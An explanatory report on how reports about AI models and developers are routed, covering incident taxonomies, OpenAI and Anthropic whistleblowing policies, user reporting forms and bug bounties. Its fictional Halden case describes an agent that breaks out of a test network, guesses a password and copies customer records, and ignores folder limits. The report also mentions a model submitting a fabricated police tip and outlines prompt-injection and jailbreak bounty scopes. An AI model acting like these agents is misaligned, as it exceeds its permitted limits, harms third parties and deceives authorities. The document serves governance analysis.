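# How AI developers route reports of misconduct by models and labs

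## Who reports what, and to whom

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models and offer them through chat products, programming tools and agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it do things like run commands, open web pages and fill in forms. Sometimes a model does something harmful, a person uses one to do harm, or its developer breaks a rule, and somebody who notices tells somebody else. A report is a message telling someone with power to act that a model or a developer has done, or may do, something wrong. The recipient can be a person, a team, an agency or the public.

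Who receives a report affects what can be done about it. A security engineer can fix a vulnerability in a test system but cannot discipline the executive who ordered the test to go ahead, while a compliance officer can open an inquiry into the executive but may not understand the vulnerability. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that officials need a shared way to describe what goes wrong before they can decide how to respond. Companies need one too, because how someone labels an event largely determines who receives the report.

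### Four things people report

Misuse means using a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, such as running a fraud or planning an attack. The wrongdoer is the person using the model, and the developer can close that person's account.

A flaw is a reproducible weakness in a model or its safeguards, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. For example, a prompt that reliably gets a model past its refusals (a "jailbreak") is a flaw as soon as someone discovers it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares existing reporting forms and builds a common one, defines a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security specialists tend to call conditions that may lead to an incident a "vulnerability", while safety engineers tend to call them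 a "hazard".

A safety incident is an event in which a model's behaviour or use caused harm or came close to it. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a narrower class, the "control incident", in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a cyber incident by its target, a computer system or its information, so an event can be both. If an outsider steered the agent, for instance by hiding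 commands in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it as a control incident. NIST is considering a similar division for its general handbook on incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Misconduct is a breach of law, policy or public commitment by a company or its staff. People also use the word loosely for a model's unauthorised actions, but a model is not an employee and has not agreed to any policy, so its actions are easier to classify as flaws and incidents. Much of what worries people who work on AI is not misconduct by this definition either. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite 13 current and former employees of OpenAI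 and Google DeepMind who complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "AI Safety Concerns" separately from "Misconduct". It gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of company policy on the safe development of AI as misconduct. So an employee who finds that a colleague skipped a required test cannot be sure which category applies until she knows whether he skipped it intentionally.

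One event can be all four things at once. In a fictional example, a developer called Halden is testing an agent on a practice copy of a company network, where the task is to fetch a file. The contractor who runs the test earns a bonus for completed tasks. Against Halden's rules, he adds a line telling the agent to try addresses outside the practice network if it gets stuck. The agent does get stuck, and the practice network has an open connection to the internet. The agent finds a real server belonging to a freight company called Portway, guesses a factory-set password and copies several hundred customer records.

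The contractor's line is misuse. The agent also has a flaw, because it had standing instructions never to leave the practice network and disregards them again whenever Halden repeats the run. The event is a safety incident because Portway has lost control of its customers' data. A manager at Halden also committed misconduct by signing a form stating that his team had checked the network's isolation, as Halden publicly promises to do before every such run, when nobody had. All of these descriptions are true, but they call for different remedies. The facts behind them also come to light at different times, so a report sent on the first day covers only the part its sender has seen.

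### Reporters and recipients

Staff are often the first to see a problem because they have the logs, the unreleased models and the meeting notes. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Enormous numbers of users see what a model does in ordinary life, but they seldom learn why. Outside researchers look for flaws and can often reproduce them, but they have trouble finding the right place to report them. Longpre and colleagues report that developers often keep two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Third-party evaluators, the outside bodies that a developer allows to test its models or examine its practices, may have more access to the system than other outsiders, but on terms the developer has agreed to.

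Victims are a less obvious source of reports, because a person or firm that suffers harm may not know that an AI system was involved. Developers often report on themselves, but Hoefer explains that they may hesitate because a candid account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. Even so, self-reporting has been one of the main sources of public knowledge. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation, traces what the public knows of recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting by then, so GovAI infers that the rules have important gaps.

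AI models can send reports too. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* recounts that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. A police officer who receives such a tip may not know that there is no witness to interview.

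Inside a developer, product and security teams can fix problems. The compliance office, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, can investigate people, and the board of directors can overrule management. Outside the developer, regulators receive reports under a law or a voluntary scheme. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office as the recipients of developers' incident reports, and the California Attorney General as one recipient of employees' disclosures. Police deal with crimes and threats. Evaluators can receive reports as well as make them, since they may be able to rerun a test that someone else describes.

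Some reports go to the press and the public, who have no power to inspect a server. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios story in which more than two dozen sources described trouble controlling unreleased models. Members of Congress were calling for oversight soon after the Axios story appeared. Wiblin, writing as an advocate in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, defends reporting to the public because events may move too fast for legislation and companies fear that their own staff will see them as the villains. His argument also depends on the public having understood the matter correctly, which usually no one has checked before the outrage starts.

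### How a report travels

Routing is the set of rules and habits that determine who receives a report and where it goes next. OpenAI, for example, pays outsiders for finding problems under two programmes, one for security vulnerabilities and one for abuse and safety risks. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, the two programmes' teams may transfer a submission to each other if it belongs in the other programme. Routing can also fail, as it did at CISA in 2026, after a researcher found the agency's cloud access keys in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered. The researcher also tried a CISA platform intended for flaws in other organisations' systems, but the agency learned of the exposed keys only when a journalist asked about them.

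Triage is the first sorting of reports by type, credibility and urgency. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed does part of this with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the report leaves the ordinary process, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For misuse, automated systems first flag a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers then read it in context and may dismiss the flag, send the case up for closer review or ban the user.

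Splitting means sending parts of one matter, or several reports of the same matter, to different recipients. The October guidance involves some splitting. In its reporting stage, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer whose agent breaks into a system should notify the affected parties and meet its legal duties, which include cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. The developer may then voluntarily report the agent's unsanctioned behaviour to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA.

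Escalating a report means passing it to a person or body with more authority. Compliance staff at OpenAI may take a safety concern to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. An employee can also escalate a concern to a regulator without telling the company first.

Separation is a standing arrangement that keeps one class of reports in its own channel. CISA and four allied agencies advise software suppliers to keep reports of security flaws away from customer support, where, Help Net Security notes, staff may overlook them, undervalue them or disclose them by accident. OpenAI also separates reports by subject. An allegation of misconduct can lead to an investigation with interviews and findings, whereas a safety concern leads to a review of whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the company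 says is not a formal investigation. Separation gets a report to people who understand it, but makes it easier to miss that two reports concern the same event.

### The Portway case from four positions

Portway's security team sees a login at 2:10 a.m. from an unfamiliar IP address, followed by a large download. The team can't tell from its logs whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. It tells its own management, the police and the cloud company that owns the address, and Portway's lawyers start drafting letters to customers. If the cloud company eventually names Halden, Portway still needs a contact there. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers create a channel for affected third parties to contact them. If Halden has none, Portway's message probably waits in the ordinary customer support queue.

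An engineer at Halden opens the record of the run the next morning. She can read every command the agent issued, along with the contractor's extra line, and she finds the manager's signed form in the project folder. She cannot see whose records the agent copied or whether Portway has noticed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor executive, describes this division of evidence in general terms, with the agent's trajectory held by its vendor and the access logs held by the company whose systems it entered. The engineer tells the safety team about the agent. Reporting the form is harder because the person she would normally tell is the manager who signed it. She can go to compliance, use an anonymous line if Halden has one, approach the attorney general, or report only the agent.

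A regulator may receive a data breach notice from Portway and, some days later, an incident report from Halden, possibly at different offices and with no reference number in common. Officials must first classify the event, and the contractor's line matters a great deal here. If he counts as the agent's operator, the agent acted on instructions, and the break-in may not be a control incident under the federal definition. The only copy of that line is in Halden's files. The regulator can ask Halden for it, and perhaps compel Halden to hand it over, but only after learning that it exists. The regulator may also tell other agencies, and later the public.

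Meanwhile, someone who uses the released version of the same model for office work notices that it keeps opening folders she has told it to leave alone. She posts a screenshot on a forum, and a dozen people reply that they have seen the same thing. She might also fill in Halden's feedback form, where her complaint would be one of thousands. She has never heard of Portway. But her thread is decent evidence that the agent's disregard for limits wasn't just the result of one badly run test, which the engineer needs to know and the regulator would want to know.

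Researchers call this fragmentation, meaning that related reports, users or authority are spread across places that do not share information. Halden is best placed to connect the information because it has the run record, the form and, somewhere, both Portway's message and the user's complaint. It will do so only if its support, safety and compliance staff share what they have, and it also has the most to lose from the result.

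### What kinds of evidence exist

Written policies and laws are the easiest evidence to obtain. They establish whom a reporter may approach and what the recipient has promised or is required to do, but not whether the recipient does it. A promise may also be less binding than it seems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) warns that an internal policy creates no legally enforceable right unless the company says so explicitly and does not disclaim it in the employment contract.

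Case reports trace the path one message took, with dates and names. CISA's account of its lost warning is unusually good evidence because the agency was describing its own failure. But the public mostly hears of cases that somebody chose to disclose, so even a long list of them is a poor guide to how often reports get lost. Audits and counts are meant to supply that frequency. Longpre and colleagues, for example, found that three of the 12 reporting systems they examined allow anonymous reports. Incident totals are harder to interpret, because a rise can mean more accidents or more willingness to admit to them.

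Experiments can isolate a cause. A researcher can give a model fabricated evidence of fraud, change one instruction or one available tool, and record whether the model alerts anybody. The setting is artificial, though, and a model may behave differently outside it. Studies of online communities follow real people, sometimes many thousands of them, as discussion of one subject spreads over several forums, but it is debatable how far their findings apply to a compliance office. Theories of accountability, which concern who must answer to whom and with what consequences, contain no facts about Halden or any real developer. They can help researchers identify failures to look for, such as several offices each assuming that another has taken up the case, but researchers need records of actual reports to find out whether offices behave that way.

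## What company policies tell staff who have a concern

An engineer who finds a false safety form will probably first look up her employer's instructions on raising a concern. Most AI developers don't publish these instructions. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Both companies give enough detail for a reader to trace who handles a report at each step.

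### Two procedures at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's original three-page policy (2024), staff had a responsibility to speak up about misconduct, and reports went through the company's legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that this gave the lawyers a conflict of interest, because they would also have to respond on the company's behalf. In the 2026 version, the Compliance team coordinates reports, and there are separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns.

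Under OpenAI's current policy, employees can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal team or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Anyone who receives a report and can't resolve it should pass it to someone who can. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to an investigation team, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. OpenAI may not investigate a report that is too vague. Otherwise, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.

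The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and agrees on the outcome, including any discipline, with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days of the original report, barring extenuating circumstances, and a message when the matter closes. The investigation itself may last much longer than 30 days. SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, also calls for monthly updates, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no commitment to these in OpenAI's policy. For some complaints, including harassment and discrimination, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

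OpenAI wants staff to raise a safety concern first in the ordinary course of work, for example in a research discussion or a launch meeting. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. They may decide that it is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, in which case the review can end. Or they may escalate it, if necessary as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee.

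This review covers who is making the decision and what information they are using, so the reviewers do not have to determine whether the decision is correct. It is not a formal investigation. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance promises to tell the reporter when it is over. OpenAI also warns staff that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

### Whether safety concerns need a different procedure

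OpenAI says it treats safety concerns differently because evaluating them takes a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. Suppose two researchers read the same test results, and one thinks a safeguard is strong enough for release while the other doesn't. An investigator who usually handles expense fraud would have little to add. Opening a formal case might also make things worse, because a colleague who merely reached a different judgement would be accused of wrongdoing.

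OpenAI can be criticized for giving the most serious concerns the weaker procedure. An employee who reports a colleague's padded expenses can expect an investigator, an update within a month and a finding, while one who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon can expect a review of who is making the decision. AIWI adds that the second employee has no stated right of appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee if she disagrees with the outcome. She therefore depends on Compliance to take her concern past senior leaders, and OpenAI has not published enough to show how independent Compliance is of them.

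OpenAI's reasons apply well to concerns about a judgement, such as "This safeguard is too weak". But interviews and documents are a good way to establish facts, such as whether anybody ran a test. The policy does send some factual allegations to investigators, namely breaches of AI safety law and intentional breaches of the company's own safety rules. However, it often takes an investigation to find out whether a breach was intentional. It would make more sense to investigate whenever there are facts to establish, and to consider intent when deciding on discipline. If a statute obliges a developer to follow its published safety framework, even a careless departure from the framework breaks the law, and so is misconduct under OpenAI's definition.

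If Halden, the fictional developer whose test agent broke into a freight company, had copied OpenAI's policy word for word, the engineer would report the manager's false form to Compliance as misconduct and raise the agent's disregard for its limits with colleagues in the ordinary way. Compliance would then know about the form, and the safety team would know about the agent. Compliance tracks every concern it receives, but the policy has no instruction to look for related concerns raised elsewhere.

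This is harder if the engineer wants to stay anonymous. Only a few people can have opened that project folder. If she talks openly about the agent in the morning and an anonymous report about the form arrives in the afternoon, the manager can guess who sent it. The engineer might protect herself by keeping quiet about one of the two, which would leave a recipient without all the facts.

OpenAI may eventually set out a more definite route for reporting the agent's behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in September that it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The framework would cover incidents during training, evaluation and deployment.

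### Whom OpenAI staff may tell outside the company

OpenAI encourages staff to report internally but lets them go to an outside authority without telling the company, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. Its policy lists the Securities and Exchange Commission (which regulates financial markets), two federal agencies for employment and labour disputes, Congress, and any other public body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. The policy also links to the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a potentially catastrophic safety issue.

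All of these are public authorities, not journalists, academics or safety organisations. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including media leaks, as an example of misconduct, so an employee who tells a newspaper about a skipped test could be investigated herself.

In announcing the policy, OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, citing the technology's implications for national security, but they keep the right to make legally protected disclosures. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because the evidence for a safety concern is often confidential. An engineer can say that a test went badly without revealing a secret, but she may need the test results to prove it.

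Some OpenAI staff work with outside evaluators as part of their jobs, but the policy does not explain when a conversation with an evaluator becomes an unauthorised disclosure. This matters to staff because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the employees dispute this account.

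OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that places assessors from four outside organisations within the company. According to Apollo Research, one of the four, assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Even so, they may be unable to keep an employee's report confidential from the company.

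The protection OpenAI's policy describes also depends on where an employee works. In an appendix for European Union countries, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances. These include cases where the employee has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit, where there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and where she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the loss of evidence. An employee in Dublin may therefore have a protected route to a newspaper that the policy does not offer a colleague in San Francisco. In the same appendix, OpenAI promises not to disclose a reporter's identity without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI notes that staff elsewhere cannot tell whether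 they have similar protection.

### Anthropic's channel for broken safety commitments

Anthropic's published staff policy covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because Anthropic handles other violations of law and other misconduct under policies it had not published. Staff submit reports through NAVEX, a commercial tool that allows them to remain anonymous. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's President if they concern the officer's own behaviour. The channel also seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations, though AIWI was still trying to confirm whom it covers.

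Reports about the officer's behaviour may be more common than that exception suggests. Under the scaling policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and receives and addresses reports that the company has broken it. An employee who believes that Anthropic released a model in breach of the policy is therefore quite likely to be complaining about a decision the officer approved based on his own interpretation. This makes the alternative recipient important for ordinary complaints about releases, even when nobody suspects the officer of bad faith.

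Anthropic describes three channels for staff with safety concerns on its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices. An emergency alert system covers incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum lets staff share concerns and suggest improvements. An anonymous channel is specifically for possible violations of commitments under the scaling policy. Unlike OpenAI, which separates misconduct from safety, Anthropic divides safety concerns by urgency and by whether they involve a written commitment.

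Anthropic's commitments are also spread over more than one document. In December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its scaling policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers the risk that models will help people carry out cyberattacks, but the scaling policy has no capability threshold for that risk. An employee who discovers that someone skipped a cyber test may therefore have found a breach of the compliance framework but not of the scaling policy, and the published descriptions don't make clear whether the anonymous channel is meant for her. Anthropic's internal documents may well do so.

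Halden's engineer would have the same difficulty under Anthropic's arrangements. The emergency system might cover the break-in, but its description refers to harmful uses of the company's services, and her agent was running in an internal test. The false form belongs in the anonymous channel only if Halden's version of the scaling policy includes a commitment to check the network's isolation. Otherwise it falls under one of the unpublished policies on misconduct.

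### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously of possible noncompliance. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff choose who receives a report, and the options must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The change log lists no amendment to the reporting procedure between April and July, so the choice of recipients most likely arrived with the February rewrite.

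The July edition also requires that any report about the officer go to at least one board member, whereas the December staff policy named the President as the recipient. A President who sits on the board would satisfy both texts, so the practical difference may be small. The provisions on follow-up are more substantial. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting each report and its findings, and correcting any problems it confirms. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also notify the public.

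Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms (contractual bans on criticising the company) in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff may reveal the existence of any such clause. The promise protects criticism, but does not by itself release anyone from a duty of confidentiality.

Staff gained a better channel, but the rewrite probably reduced what they can report through it. In the previous edition, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The current edition separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It also introduces Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which Anthropic describes as setting public goals rather than hard commitments. An employee who sees the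 company miss one of those goals may have a serious concern, but the miss is hard to call noncompliance.

Anthropic redacts parts of its published risk assessments and expects employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, its policy was to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. The change is a sensible security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

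The table compares OpenAI's two procedures with the one that Anthropic has published.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: noncompliance with the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Manager, Compliance, human resources, legal, security or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in ordinary work; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to the officer |
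| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict of interest | Check before assignment | No specific rule | President (December 2025 text); at least one board member (July 2026 text) |
| Question for the recipient | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding with enough information? | Did the company depart from the scaling policy? |
| Timing | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline | "Promptly" in the July 2026 text, with no number of days |
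| Role of the board | Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | Safety and Security Committee may receive the concern | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |

Anthropic's rule on informing the board is firmer than either of OpenAI's two rules, because OpenAI's policy leaves someone to decide whether the board should know. OpenAI's policy is more specific about when a person who reports misconduct will hear back. The comparison is uneven, though, because OpenAI's policy covers almost anything that could go wrong at work, while Anthropic's covers only one voluntary framework.

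### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, whose more than 35 signatories included former AI company employees, academics and legal experts. That December, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. On 27 January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had yet to publish, and did not mention Mistral. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether it would publish its policy. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

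Transformer reports that some executives fear staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. That fear might justify limiting what a policy permits, but it is a poor reason to hide the policy, since a list of recipients and deadlines reveals very little about how to build a model. Publishing the policy also helps staff, many of whom, according to AIWI, don't learn that their company has a reporting system until it is too late to use it.

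The campaign's effect is less clear. AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy and judged that the 2026 version wholly or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived. AIWI also credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems a little generous, since California had enacted SB 53 less than three months earlier and AIWI itself had been campaigning since the summer.

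### What a policy cannot show

A policy doesn't show whether a company keeps its promises, so AIWI distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing results, such as the number of reports, the proportion that are anonymous and how often people who report concerns suffer retaliation. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting channel, and informally shared some information about how the channel is used in a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monitoring or regular reports to the board.

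OpenAI may do several of the things AIWI wants without having written them down for staff, so a missing provision doesn't prove that the practice is missing too. The same uncertainty applies to companies that publish nothing. AIWI thinks their systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed. An unwritten safeguard is of little use to an employee deciding whether to report, because she has no reason to rely on it.

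How well a policy protects staff from retaliation is especially hard to judge from its text. OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone raised a concern, or to discourage people from doing so. The definition covers subtle forms such as isolating an employee, but excludes honest feedback and performance management. Whether an action counts as retaliation therefore depends on the employer's motive, and the employer has most of the evidence about that. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation.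 If such a dispute reached court, the company might also try to withhold its internal discussions of the report as confidential legal advice. AIWI observes that OpenAI's policy gives no assurance that it won't.

Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission suggest that reporting a concern internally carries real risks, but they don't establish that it is riskier than reporting externally. AIWI cites the commission's records as showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involve people who first reported inside their company. But most people report internally first, including those behind 75% of the commission's successful cases in 2021, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally dangerous. The gap between the two percentages may mean that internal reporting is riskier, or only that an employer can't retaliate for a report to the regulator that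 it doesn't know about. Neither figure is specific to AI companies.

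## Company channels for users, outside researchers and the police

Users who complain about a model don't risk their jobs, but the developer can close their accounts, and outside researchers may also risk a lawsuit. Both groups seldom know anyone at the company, so they have to use the buttons, forms and mailboxes it provides, each meant for certain kinds of report. Companies also screen users' conversations for signs of danger and sometimes report what they find to the police.

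### Buttons, forms and mailboxes

A ChatGPT user who gets a worrying answer can tap the thumbs-down button underneath, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". This ties the complaint to the message, so the user doesn't have to describe it. OpenAI has similar menus for shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that other people build). OpenAI's instructions don't promise a reply.

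People can also report possible policy violations and illegal content through a web form. On OpenAI's *Report Content* form, they give a web address if they have one, explain why they think the content is illegal and, if possible, name the law. They must also attest that the report is accurate and in good faith. OpenAI keeps the report confidential and says that the reporter should receive an acknowledgement. If it takes action, it notifies the owner of the content, but it says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it will tell the reporter the outcome only "as appropriate". It gives no deadline for its review and warns that it may act against people who misuse the process, for instance by submitting manifestly unfounded notices.

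OpenAI says that both automated systems and trained staff review these reports. Some go to a Model Quality team, which can stop ChatGPT from relying on an unreliable website. So people with quite different complaints use the same form, and OpenAI sorts the reports.

OpenAI lets people report a shared conversation without signing in (*How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*). The French developer Mistral AI normally requires a name, an email address and the full web address of the content. Named reporters are easier to question, but someone afraid of the person they are reporting may give up when asked for a name.

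Anthropic has a mailbox where users can report safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns, and a separate form for security vulnerabilities. It also accepts informal reports from researchers it is in touch with. A mailbox suits complaints that don't fit a form's preset categories, but senders may leave out essential details, such as which model they were using.

Forms for reporting content don't suit problems with agents. In the fictional Halden case, the office worker whose agent keeps opening forbidden folders has no offensive text to link to. She could press the thumbs-down button, but the problem is what the agent did on her computer, and the message above the button may look polite. Portway, the freight company that lost its customers' records, is worse off because it has never used Halden's product. It has no conversation to report, only an IP address and a log of the intrusion.

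### What the bounty programmes accept

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw and reports it privately. Bounties work well for ordinary software because an engineer can reproduce a flaw in, say, a login page, fix it and check the fix. The right contact is also fairly easy to find, because many websites carry a small standard file for security researchers. In April 2025, OpenAI's file listed an email address and a link to OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties.

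OpenAI originally excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty. TechTarget reported in 2023 that the company did not regard them as discrete bugs that it could fix directly, and wanted researchers to report them through a separate form. This reasoning has some merit. If a model explains how to pick a lock when a user asks in verse, its developer can quickly block that poem, but teaching the model to recognise the same request in any style requires research.

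In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which mainly covers agents. It accepts reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, perhaps hidden in a web page, takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme also covers ways of evading an account ban, and other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue with clear steps for fixing it.

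Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. It drew a similar distinction in 2023. Otherwise, a researcher with a jailbreak has to wait for a private campaign and apply to join it.

The private campaigns are mostly about biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experienced testers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the challenge, offering $25,000 for the first prompt to work on all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to get them answered with several prompts. Under the current rules, OpenAI takes applications continuously, asks for the applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and requires a non-disclosure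 agreement. It has also been narrowing the scope to one model, GPT-5.6.

The table shows where five findings would go at OpenAI.

| Finding | Destination | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A user can reach data or features beyond her permissions | Security Bug Bounty | It is a security vulnerability |
| Text on a web page takes over someone's agent | Safety Bug Bounty | It works at least half the time |
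| A banned user can get back in | Safety Bug Bounty | It exploits a weakness in account controls |
| One prompt defeats the safeguards on biology | Private bio bounty | OpenAI accepts the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| A prompt makes the model swear | Neither public bounty | Ordinary feedback only |

The second and third findings could easily look like security problems to the person who makes them, so it helps that OpenAI's two teams can transfer reports to each other, but this doesn't help when both programmes exclude a finding. A researcher who discovers a serious jailbreak by accident, without having applied to a campaign, may have only the feedback form to report it through, even though OpenAI pays $25,000 for the same work in a campaign.

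Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in its classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations for dangerous requests, through programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. A jailbreak that defeats the classifiers may therefore earn a reward, while one that only changes the model's tone is a matter for the safety mailbox. Google took an approach similar to OpenAI's when it launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It offered rewards for attacks that make an AI product take unauthorised actions or leak private data, but excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which it asked people to report with the feedback tools inside its products.

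Smaller companies often have no channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their policies. The paper classes 39% of vendors as restrictive, meaning they either reject reports about AI or have no channel. Since 36% have no channel, outright refusals seem to be rare. Another 44% accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI, so a researcher has to submit a finding to learn whether the vendor wants it.

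### Safe harbour

Someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour has to ask it for dangerous things. In the developer's monitoring systems, the tester appears as a stranger trying to get instructions for a weapon, which the terms of service usually forbid. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who do such testing in good faith and within stated rules.

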